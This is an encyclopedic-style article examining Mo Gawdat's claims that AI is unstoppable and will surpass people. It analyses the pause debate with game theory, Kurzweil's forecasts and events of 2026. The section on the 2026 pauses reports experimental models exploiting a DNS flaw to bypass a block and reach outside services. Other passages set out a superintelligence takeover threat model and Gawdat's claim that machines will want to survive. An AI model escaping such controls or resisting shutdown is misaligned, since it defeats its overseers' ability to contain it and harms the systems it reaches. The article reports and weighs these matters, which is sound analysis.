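# Mo Gawdat's "three inevitables" of AI

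## The three claims and how they spread

Mo Gawdat's "three inevitables" are the predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) will happen whatever anyone does to stop it, that it will become smarter than people, and that bad things will happen along the way. Gawdat, an Egyptian author and former technology executive, set them out in *Scary Smart*, a book for general readers that Macmillan published in 2021. By the end of the book he adds a fourth, hopeful inevitable, which retellings often omit, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will prefer abundance to destruction. The claims reached a mass audience through podcasts, above all *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, an interview that the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett released on his podcast The Diary of a CEO on June 1, 2023.

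### Gawdat's career and how outlets label him

Gawdat spent most of his career on the business side of technology, though he told Bartlett that he wrote code well into his fifties. He began at IBM, moved to the computer company NCR and then to Microsoft, and joined Google in 2007, according to the host of a 2022 webcast by the property-finance firm Walker & Dunlop. At Google he was vice president of emerging markets for seven years. He then became chief business officer of Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects such as self-driving cars.

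Gawdat was chief business officer of Google X, a much smaller job than chief business officer of Google, and outlets often confuse the two. *Former Google executive warns about AI's threat to mankind* (2021), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, gave him the Google title. Burleigh's *AI is gutting workforces* (2025), in Fortune, used the Google title in a photo caption and the correct one in the text below it. His publisher Pan Macmillan's page for *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, an extract from his book, has the right title at the top and the wrong one in the blurb at the bottom. The American podcaster Scott Galloway, introducing Gawdat's *Grief and Happiness* (2023), accurately called him a "former senior executive at Google".

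Bartlett also promoted Gawdat as a "whistleblower" in the title of The Diary of a CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026). The show's own description of the episode lists forecasts, opinions about the head of OpenAI and advice to listeners, but it includes no disclosure of wrongdoing that an employer had hidden. Gawdat has also worked for Flight Story, a media company that Bartlett co-founded. His biography for Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, another podcast interview, lists him as the company's Chief AI Officer.

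### AGI, superintelligence and singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, though people disagree about the definition and about whether AGI has arrived. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every mental task. Gawdat tends to treat the two as the same. On The Diary of a CEO in 2023, he described AGI as the moment when many specialized neural networks combine into one or more brains, each "massively more intelligent than humans". Most researchers would call that superintelligence. The difference matters when he says that AGI is close or already here, because a machine could match people without far exceeding them.

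Gawdat uses "singularity" to mean the point at which machines surpass people and the future stops being predictable. He borrows the image from physics, where the known laws hold up to the edge of a black hole but nobody can be sure they hold beyond it. In 2021 he told RNZ that prediction fails after this point "because the rules of the game have changed so much". Others use the word for runaway technological growth, as the investment firm Walter Scott did in its introduction to *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness* (Gawdat, 2023), the edited text of his speech to its research conference in Edinburgh.

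Gawdat's three inevitables concern the approach to the singularity and the moment of reaching it. The fourth concerns what superior machines will want afterwards, which by his own definition cannot be predicted.

### From "mistakes" to "dystopia"

A diagram in *Scary Smart* states the three claims most briefly. They open a larger scheme, followed by the instincts and qualities Gawdat ascribes to intelligent machines, a set of facts, and things for the reader to do. One of the instincts is survival; he told RNZ that the machines "will not want to" perish. The inevitables are premises for the appeal that the book builds towards. In the published extract, Gawdat writes "AI is coming. We can't prevent it" and turns at once to what people can do instead. He has no interest in a movement to ban or control AI, and little faith in votes and petitions. He wants readers to boycott AI that sells, spies,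 gambles or kills, and to use and praise the kinds that help people. The first inevitable is his reason for putting effort into shaping AI and none into stopping it.

The wording has drifted since.

| Occasion | First claim | Second claim | Third claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scary Smart*, 2021 | "AI will happen" | "The machines will outsmart us" | "Mistakes will happen" |
| Walker & Dunlop, 2022 (the host's words) | "Artificial intelligence is here to stay" | "Artificial intelligence will outsmart humans" | "Bad things will happen" |
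| Gawdat, speech of May 10, 2023 | "there will be no stopping AI" | "AI will be smarter than us" | "something will go out of control" |
| The Diary of a CEO, June 1, 2023 | "AI will not be stopped" | "significantly smarter" | "bad things will happen" |

Of the three claims, only the third changes meaning between versions. Hardly anyone would deny that mistakes will happen with a new technology, as they have with all the old ones. "Bad things" is wider because it includes harm that people do on purpose, and "out of control" is a stronger claim again. Gawdat softened that last version immediately, telling the Edinburgh audience that the world would never get Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and that his worries were jobs and the gap in wealth and power. Three weeks later, talking to Bartlett, he gave the third inevitable another meaning. The two had been discussing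 songs made with a synthetic copy of the rapper Drake's voice, and Gawdat said that the third inevitable was the question of what life looks like "when you no longer need Drake".

A bigger change came in August 2025, in The Diary of a CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025). Gawdat now called the first inevitable the "first dilemma", but still meant a race that keeps accelerating because no competitor trusts the others to stop. His "second dilemma" replaced the old second inevitable with the point at which people hand over control to AI completely, an event he looks forward to. He also predicted a dystopia lasting 12 to 15 years, with "no escaping that", in place of the mistakes predicted in *Scary Smart*. He presented this as a change of mind, since in 2023 he had still thought that people could alter the course.

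A few exchanges later, Gawdat backed away from the new wording. He told Bartlett that it was "completely within our hands" to change what AI magnifies, and that people only lacked the awareness to do it. If people could avert the outcome by choosing to, his claim is a forecast about their choices, which is weaker than a claim of inevitability. It also needs different evidence, since a long record of AI accidents would support the 2021 wording but do very little to support the 2025 one.

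Gawdat was writing his next AI book, *Alive*, during these changes. He posted a draft in installments for paying subscribers. In one installment, *Broken Promises* (Gawdat, 2025), he asks readers to blame neither AI nor the engineers who built it. The publisher scheduled *Alive* (Gawdat, 2026) for October 15, 2026, and describes it as a survival guide that he wrote alongside "Trixie", an AI character he put together from several AI platforms. The listing for a later edition (Gawdat, 2027) presents the book as building on *Scary Smart*, but that doesn't establish whether it still includes the three inevitables.

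### How the warning traveled

Early coverage was modest. Hugo Rifkind interviewed Gawdat for The Times in September 2021, the New Zealand Herald reprinted the piece, and RNZ had Gawdat on air that October. Rifkind was persuaded of the danger but doubted the remedy. In the book, Gawdat had ruled out a change of course by the few thousand people who direct AI, from advertisers to generals, so Rifkind asked why everybody else should find it easier to change. "It's not," Gawdat answered. "But it is the only way."

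Gawdat later said that most of the media didn't want to discuss AI in 2021, and that ChatGPT changed this. In the spring of 2023 he was addressing investors in Edinburgh, and on June 1 Bartlett released the interview as an "emergency episode". Bartlett opened by calling it probably the most important episode he had ever recorded and warning that it might upset people. When asked whether this was an emergency, Gawdat replied, "I don't like the word. It is an urgency." He feared that panic would lead to a repeat of the Covid response, in which governments blamed one another when they should have worked together. Bartlett later explained that he had pressed the point because he had read in the business literature that leaders who want a company to change must first stage a crisis, and he thought the public would not act without a sense of emergency either.

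Other shows presented him the same way. The title of Young and Profiting's *Mo Gawdat* episode also calls him an "Ex-Google Officer" and includes a warning about the dangers of AI. Galloway had him on the Prof G Pod that summer.

In the podcast episode of August 4, 2025, Bartlett suggested that AI would create new jobs, and Gawdat called the idea "absolute crap". When Bartlett asked how he could be so sure, Gawdat said that he was not sure about anything and that it would be "very arrogant to assume that I know", then restated his belief that it was "100% crap". Two days later Burleigh led with the "100% crap" and left out Gawdat's admission that he was not sure. Her article never mentions the three inevitables. By then the press was quoting Gawdat's forecasts about work without the argument that had once connected them.

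Bartlett's June 1, 2026 episode went further in the same direction. Its full title includes "You Only Have 3 Years Left Before This Hits!", and its description opens with the claims that AGI has already arrived and that 30 percent of jobs will disappear by 2027. The chapter list still covers Gawdat's first claim, though not by name, with questions about joining the AI arms race and what China would do if the United States stopped.

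### The yellow ball

Gawdat's favorite evidence is an experiment he saw at Google X. Engineers had set up rows of robot arms in front of trays of children's toys and left them to learn on their own how to pick things up. The arms failed for weeks. Then one lifted a soft yellow ball and showed it to the camera, and soon all of them could do it. He told Bartlett that this was when he decided to leave.

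The timing differs between versions of the story. In Rifkind's interview, all the arms could pick up the ball the next day and could pick up anything two days after that. In the Walker & Dunlop webcast, every arm "suddenly" learned to pick up the yellow ball and "very quickly" learned to pick up every toy. On The Diary of a CEO, the first success came on a Friday after lunch, and by Monday morning every arm was picking up every yellow ball.

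Gawdat names no study when he tells the story. The closest published match is a Google grasping experiment described in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016). These were plausibly the arms he walked past, but this is an inference. Over two months, the researchers ran between 6 and 14 arms at a time and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts. Each arm had an over-the-shoulder camera and a metal bin of household and office objects in front of it. A neural network learned to estimate, from the camera image and a proposed movement, the probability of a successful grasp. The system repeatedly chose the movement with the highest estimate. To judge whether a grasp had worked, it checked how far the fingers had closed, then dropped whatever it was holding and compared pictures of the bin before and after.

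Two parts of Gawdat's account fit this well. Nobody showed the arms how to grasp or labeled the data by hand; people only swapped the objects and switched the system on. The arms also learned together, because all their attempts went into training one shared network, which the researchers updated four times during the two months. An update could improve every arm at once, so a visitor who passed by on a Friday and again on a Monday might well have seen a sudden improvement.

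The experiment does not support the account of sudden mastery. Arms making random movements already succeeded on 10 to 30 percent of attempts, so a first success after weeks of failure would be strange. Progress after that was gradual. Levine and colleagues trained versions of the network on growing shares of the data and tested them on new objects, counting failures over the first 30 grasps from a bin. The failure rate was 47.5 percent with roughly the first eighth of the data, 36.7 percent with a quarter, 25 percent with half and 17.5 percent with all of it. In a separate test, in which the arm put each object back after picking it up, the finished system failed 20 times in 100. A hand-designed system failed 35 times, but the trained one was still far from able to pick up "anything at all". The researchers also warned that the skill would not readily transfer to a very different robot or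 to objects on a shelf.

Gawdat also concludes from the ball that the arms were already better than people at picking it up, and that there was "a sentience to them". The study contains no comparison with people. As for sentience, the machine had learned to estimate well whether a gripper would close on something. The experiment is decent evidence that machines can acquire skills nobody programmed and share them across many bodies, but poor evidence for the speed that makes the story frightening.

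### The Facebook chatbots

*Scary Smart* also draws on a popular story from 2017, citing a source in which Facebook "shut down" two chatbots because they had invented their own language. The researchers had trained two programs to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The programs earned points for good deals but not for intelligible English, so when both kept learning from each other, their messages turned into repetitive strings of words. The researchers wanted a program that could negotiate with people, so they kept one of the two fixed during training, which held the language close to English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, complained publicly about the coverage and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. The drift away from English was real, and researchers had seen similar drift before, but the headlines about a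 panicked shutdown were false.

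## Can AI development be stopped?

Gawdat's first inevitable is that AI can't be stopped. He told The Diary of a CEO in 2023 that the reason is "humanity's inability to trust the other guy", not anything technical. A company that stops while its rivals carry on will lose its business to them. If someone forces the rivals to stop too, they may keep working in secret. Even if every company stops honestly, there is still a 14-year-old writing code in a garage. Gawdat compared this reasoning, "If I don't, someone else will," to that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

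The argument is strong because every developer could sincerely want a halt and still carry on. Gawdat wants one himself, and told Bartlett that there was no rush and that nobody needed a better video editor. Bartlett replied, as a competitor with shareholders would, that if Gawdat's company waited, his own would use the time to replace half its team with AI, raise its profits and perhaps buy Gawdat's. Elon Musk provided a real example in 2023 when he signed an open letter asking for a pause and then, according to an article on AIPressRoom, set up a new AI company.

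### Pichai's reply to the open letter

That letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter had 27,565 signatures by May 5, 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

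Gawdat's main evidence that this was hopeless is the response of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In the version Gawdat gave Bartlett, Pichai answered "I cannot stop", because if others did not stop, "my company goes to hell".

Pichai's own statement was more conditional. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, reported his interview on the podcast Hard Fork. When the hosts asked why he could not simply email his engineers to tell them to pause, Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He then said that there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved", and that AI was too important not to regulate. Gawdat knew about this condition, because he had told investors in Edinburgh three weeks before the podcast came out that Pichai could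 not stop "without government co-ordination".

Pichai's reply is therefore good evidence that one company will not pause by itself, but it is not evidence against a pause that governments impose on every company, which the signatories had asked for as a fallback. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, describes the race between companies much as Gawdat does. He says in the AIPressRoom article that company heads "all know they can't pause alone", since rivals would outcompete them and someone who didn't want to pause would take their jobs. He concludes that governments must make everyone pause. He and Gawdat disagree about whether governments can end the race.

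Others thought that involving governments would only turn competition between companies into competition between countries. Fortune (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the six-month pause because "it will simply benefit China". He preferred to bring everyone together to discuss guardrails.

### What "AI will happen" covers

The phrase combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI will exist and spread. That was a safe prediction in 2021, and nobody in this dispute denies it. Even the letter's signatories wanted to hold back only the largest new models. The second is that no pause is possible, which a single developer can disprove by stopping for a while. The third, and boldest, is that someone will build superintelligence.

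A pause does not refute the claim about superintelligence, because work can resume afterwards. Gawdat told Bartlett that an economic crisis or a natural disaster might slow AI down, but that eventually somebody would remember the "sorcery" of 2023 and rebuild the machine. This is the best version of his first inevitable, because people who want to prevent superintelligence have to stop everyone capable of building it, every year, and a single failure is enough for it to be built. The spread of chatbots does not come close to proving this claim.

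### The race as a game

In Edinburgh, Gawdat called a six-month halt impossible because of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Whether AI development fits this description depends on what each outcome is worth to each side. The numbers below are invented and show what one side gets; the other side's position is the same.

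| One side's choice | If the other side pauses | If the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when winning is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when winning is itself dangerous | 2 | 1 |

Suppose first that winning is safe. If the other side pauses, a side gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the other side races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both sides race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Trust doesn't help, because even a side that was certain its rival would pause would gain by racing.

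Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous, perhaps because the winner cannot control what it has built, and so is worth only 2. Each side now prefers to pause if the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and each side's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If the other side pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above 50 percent. Gawdat blames mistrust for the race, and mistrust is the central problem in an assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma that he names, each side would be tempted to cheat even if it trusted the other.

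Even a true prisoner's dilemma can end in cooperation if the sides face the same choice repeatedly. If both pause in every round until one cheats, and both then race for good, cheating brings 4 once and 1 in each later round, while continuing to pause brings 3 in every round. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the one before it, pausing is better when 3/(1 − *d*) is greater than 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which is true when *d* is above one third. The result holds only if each side can see what the other is doing, and Gawdat's argument about a secret laboratory challenges that condition. It also fails if the first side to build superintelligence wins permanently, because then there are no later rounds.

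### Who thinks which game it is

Few people arguing about a pause use these terms, but their advice shows which payoffs they assume. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, that signal would be useless because China would do best by racing ahead. The signal makes sense if Chinese leaders would rather pause together than win alone, but doubt that the United States feels the same. Lifland allows that China may be determined to race regardless, in which case he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

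Schmidt's objection and President Donald Trump's both assume the prisoner's dilemma, or at least a rival that will not pause. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But he also wants the field to slow down, and asks the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

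Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take an extreme position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Williams's *Book review* (2026), they argue that modern AI is grown through training, not designed, so its engineers cannot know what it wants and therefore cannot hope to control an AI much smarter than themselves. A superintelligence, they argue, would destroy humanity on purpose or by taking the resources people need, no matter who built it. They want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, with shared monitoring of the computing power needed to train such systems.

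Their premise that anyone's superintelligence would kill everyone changes the game. Racing alone, pausing alone and racing together would all end in the same disaster, and the only good outcome would be for both sides to pause. Pausing would never leave a side worse off than racing, so the two sides would have to agree about the danger but would not have to trust each other. The argument's weak point is that it depends on disaster being certain. Williams doubts that a superintelligence would want to consume everything, and thinks the authors offer few useful suggestions for curbing research. A government that thinks disaster is only possible must still weigh that risk against the disadvantages of coming second, and there is little evidence on any side of that question.

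### Technologies that people have restrained

The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that society had paused other dangerous technologies, including human cloning and germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit. Germline editing is a fair example because the tools are cheap and many laboratories have them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One person defected, and no race followed. However, no company or army stood to gain much from edited babies, whereas many expect to gain enormously from AI.

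Gawdat's own comparison, the atomic bomb, is closer in that respect. It supports him on the first step, since governments built the bomb despite the danger and several rivals soon followed. The later history supports him less. Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and most of the others had signed a treaty promising not to acquire them. Inspections helped, because making a bomb takes rare materials and large plants. Training the most advanced AI takes large data centers and specialized chips, which inspectors could also look for, so the 14-year-old in the garage is not yet a serious obstacle. He could become one during a long halt if chips kept improving, because the same training would need less equipment each year. A lasting agreement would therefore have to cover chips as well as training.

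### The objection to the word "inevitable"

Scholars of technology criticize the habit of describing a technology's course as if nobody were choosing it, which they call technological determinism. Their criticism applies to "I cannot stop", which in Gawdat's retelling means that Google would lose too much by stopping, though it sounds like a physical limit. An executive chose to continue, investors approved and a government allowed it, and any of them could have done otherwise at some loss. The letter's signatories made a related point when they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

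Calling AI development inevitable can also help make it so. In the assurance game, each side races if it thinks the other will probably race. Telling millions of listeners that nobody will ever stop lowers their estimate of *p*, the probability that the other side will hold back, and so gives them less reason to press for a pause. Gawdat could fairly reply that he is only forecasting people's choices. That forecast may well be right, but it has to be checked against what people do, and in 2026 several people did things it had ruled out.

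### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. Experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to get past a block and reach outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon counted this as OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. In September OpenAI said that it would resume training only with additional safeguards and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

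So a leading company had stopped without waiting for its rivals. Its reasons also suggest that racing can hurt the company doing it, as in the assurance game, since a developer whose models break into other people's systems is in trouble long before anyone builds superintelligence. But 11 days is too short to show whether OpenAI would hold back while a competitor overtook it.

Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident had forced it. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic put off the first stage of building its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

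Amodei also gives a reason why a careful company might not lose. He writes that some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint can help a company recruit, an advantage that Gawdat's argument leaves out. Amodei has an obvious interest in the theory, though, and he concedes that competition also drives companies to cut corners.

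The delay itself may have had little effect. Lifland reports that his group's model estimates that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. Maintaining that wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay it by about two months. These forecasts come from one model and have wide uncertainty, but they illustrate the difference between stopping a visible activity and slowing the field, both of which can be called a "pause".

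### Bills, accords and compacts

Gawdat was scornful in 2023 about the chance that governments would cooperate. When he listed good outcomes for Bartlett, he called humanity coming together the "silliest" and said the Americans and the Chinese would not reach an understanding, though he added, "But who knows?" Condon reported that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety. The agreement is much less than a joint pause, but more than Gawdat expected.

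Most of what governments did or proposed that autumn would not stop AI development. Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" through its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact, which assumes that development continues, would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

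The exception is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and its prospects are poor for now, given Trump's remark about brakes. Even if it passed, it would bind only the US in the race with China.

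### The 98 percent tax

Gawdat told The Diary of a CEO that governments should tax AI-powered businesses at 98 percent. The tax would "slow them down a little bit", as the open letter was meant to do, and raise money for people who lose their jobs or for work on keeping AI safe. He also said that people should take to the streets to make governments act, a change from his book, where he had a low opinion of votes and petitions.

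The proposal is consistent with the first inevitable if Gawdat means only that AI can be slowed but not stopped. But it fits badly with his claim in Edinburgh that governments had no power over how AI develops apart from taxation, because a state that can find and collect 98 percent of a company's profits can also inspect its data centers and license its training runs.

The design of the tax matters too. A flat tax on all AI profits would slow AI by leaving less money to invest, but racing would remain the better choice because every number in the table would shrink by the same proportion. A charge on racing alone could make pausing the better choice. If the charge took 2 points from a developer for each large training run, racing would score 2 against a rival that paused and −1 against one that raced, while pausing would still score 3 and 0.

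That holds only if both countries tax their developers. A country that did so while its rival did not would be pausing alone, for a payoff of 0. Gawdat addressed his appeal to governments around the world, but they would have to trust one another to act on it, and he says people lack that trust.

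## Will AI become smarter than people, and when?

Gawdat's second inevitable is that AI will become smarter than people if nobody stops it, and he has given more numbers for this prediction than for the other two. He argues that machines now learn for themselves, that each can copy what another has learned, and that their progress is exponential. These are good reasons to expect AI to surpass people at most mental tasks eventually, but they are weak support for his best-known figure, that AI will be a billion times smarter than people by the middle of the century.

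### Learning and copying

The introduction to *Scary Smart* compares the Google search engine of 1998 to a slave on steroids, because its servers only followed the programmers' instructions, very fast. Gawdat told The Diary of a CEO that as a young programmer he solved each problem first and then told the computer how to solve it. With AI, he said, the programmer says, "I have no idea. You figure it out." In his example, several programs guess whether a picture shows a cup, a "teacher" program scores them, and another program makes small changes to the best one before the next round.

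That method selects among random variants, whereas the networks behind today's chatbots learn more directly. The computer calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect its errors, then adjusts all of them at once to reduce those errors. Either way, nobody has to know the solution in advance, so machines are no longer limited to tasks that someone can write rules for. Machines could already beat people at some of those tasks, as IBM's Deep Blue did at chess in 1997 with largely hand-written rules.

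Gawdat says that only the driver learns from an accident, whereas every self-driving car can learn from one car's mistake, including cars not yet built. He told investors in Edinburgh that this takes "a microsecond". In practice, a company has to collect the data, retrain the network, test it and send out an update, and it does not share the result with its rivals. Copying is still a large advantage, because people cannot copy a skill from one head to another.

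Gawdat's idea that AGI would come from combining specialized networks has held up less well. He said in Edinburgh that all the world's self-driving cars amount to "just the driving bit within a human brain". Developers instead reached general-purpose AI mostly by training single networks on enormous amounts of text and finding that they could do many different tasks.

### Kurzweil's law

Gawdat told Thought Economics, an interview website, that humanity's biggest failure is not understanding the exponential function. He said that if AI's power doubles every year, it will soon be beyond people's reach. The idea comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued in his "law of accelerating returns" that information technology improves exponentially because each advance speeds the next.

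In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that the overall pace of technical change doubles every decade. Counting each decade of this century at the pace it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, which Kurzweil rounds to 20,000. In January 2022, the Canadian newspaper La Presse attributed the 20,000-year figure to Gawdat.

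Kurzweil thinks information technology itself grows faster, doubling in power about every year. Thirty doublings multiply its power by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. He concedes that nobody can predict which project will succeed, but argues that the overall trend is as dependable as the behavior of a gas, whose individual molecules are just as unpredictable.

His forecasts for the years since 2005 have a mixed record. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around the end of that decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy the same power by 2020. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card released that year for about $700, managed about 3 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations per second, less than 1/200 of the power per dollar he predicted. He thought it conservative to expect working models of the entire brain by the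 mid-2020s, but nobody has built one. Computing grew exponentially, but more slowly than he predicted, and AI advanced without the brain models he was counting on.

In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called this style of reasoning "exponentialism". He objected that plentiful computing power does not bring anyone close to programs that can do AI research. As an example, he said that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That example no longer holds, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but the gap he described between computing power and research ability has not fully closed.

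### Where "a billion times smarter" comes from

*Scary Smart* cites an unattributed forecast that by 2049 AI will be a billion times smarter "in everything" than the smartest person, a gap like that between Einstein and a housefly. RNZ reported that Gawdat credited the forecast to experts in the field. By the 2022 Walker & Dunlop webcast, the date had changed to 2045, and in 2023 he told The Diary of a CEO that "in the book, I predict" it for 2045. He was even less precise with Rifkind, saying that AI would magnify humanity "a millionfold. A billionfold."

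The most likely source is again Kurzweil, who wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". He used the same number as Gawdat but made a different claim. According to a summary of the book by the research group AI Impacts, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he was referring to the total computing capacity that the world would produce in a year. He compared this with everyone's brains combined, not with the smartest person's. At 10¹⁶ calculations per second per brain, the 6.5 billion people alive in 2005 total roughly 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a billion times that is 10³⁵. His forecast could come true without any single machine being a billion times smarter than any person.

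Kurzweil has changed the claim too. In IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), the billionfold gain applies to the whole "human machine civilization". The publisher's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, says that by 2045 people will connect their brains to AI and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold", which is a thousand times less and applies to the people themselves.

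Gawdat's own dates don't fit yearly doubling either. If a machine matches the smartest person in 2029 and then doubles in intelligence every year, it will be about a million times smarter by 2049. To be a billion times smarter by then, it would have to double every eight months, or about every six and a half months to get there by 2045. Kurzweil says the doubling speeds up, and in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* he expects a billionfold gain in 25 years. That means doubling every ten months on average, which is still too slow for Gawdat's dates.

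Some things in AI do grow faster than that. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, which would produce a billionfold gain in under 12 years. AI could then achieve a given result with a billionth of the computing it once needed, which is not the same as being a billion times smarter.

### What the ratio could measure

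A factor of a billion makes sense for calculations per second, the cost of a calculation or the number of copies running at once, but intelligence has no comparable unit. The technology writer Kelly (2017) argued in Wired that intelligence isn't a single dimension, because minds are better and worse at different things. Gawdat's comparison with a fly has the same problem. A person has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, which is far short of a billion, and a fly can't do physics at all, so a person's ability to do it isn't a multiple of the fly's.

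More computing also doesn't bring a proportional gain in ability. Training Google's robot arms on eight times as much data cut their failures only to a little over a third of the earlier level. For some problems, the gain is much smaller. In *Superintelligence*, a blog post answering the La Presse article, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, pointed out that many kinds of computation run into "an exponential wall of difficulty". Suppose that planning a route takes twice as long with each stop added. A computer a billion times faster could then handle only 30 more stops in the same time. This doesn't rule out superintelligence, because good approximate answers often take much less computing than perfect ones, but it does mean that growth in computing power can't be read as equal growth in intelligence.

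### An IQ of 1,600

Gawdat told The Diary of a CEO in June 2023 that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155, close to Einstein's 160, and that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5. Another tenfold step would give the next model an IQ of 1,600, perhaps within "a few months". Three weeks earlier, in a speech in Edinburgh, he had said that "some assumptions" implied an IQ of 1,600 for GPT-4 itself. He also said in that speech that he did not consider ChatGPT smarter than people. Editing the speech for publication may have caused some of the confusion.

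An IQ of 1,600 has no meaning for any model, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test makers set the average at 100 and scale the results so that 15 points equal one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 30,000 reaches 160. In a population of eight billion, the highest score should be about 195. A score of 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above average, far beyond any person it could be ranked against.

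The multiplication doesn't work either, because zero on the IQ scale is arbitrary. Psychologists could just as well set the average at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, which would turn Einstein's supposed 160 into 4. Ten times 4 is 40, which converts back to an IQ of 700 rather than 1,600. By Gawdat's method, GPT-3.5, which wrote fluent essays, would have had an IQ of 15.5. Even the 155 is a doubtful comparison, because a high IQ score predicts many other abilities in a person but may not in a chatbot.

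### AI's abilities in December 2026

In 2023 Gawdat also predicted that AI would "very soon" come up with things that nobody had found, though he said ChatGPT could only build a little on what people had already written. AI has since done this in mathematics. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in November 2026, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as he put it in a remark quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release,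 following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

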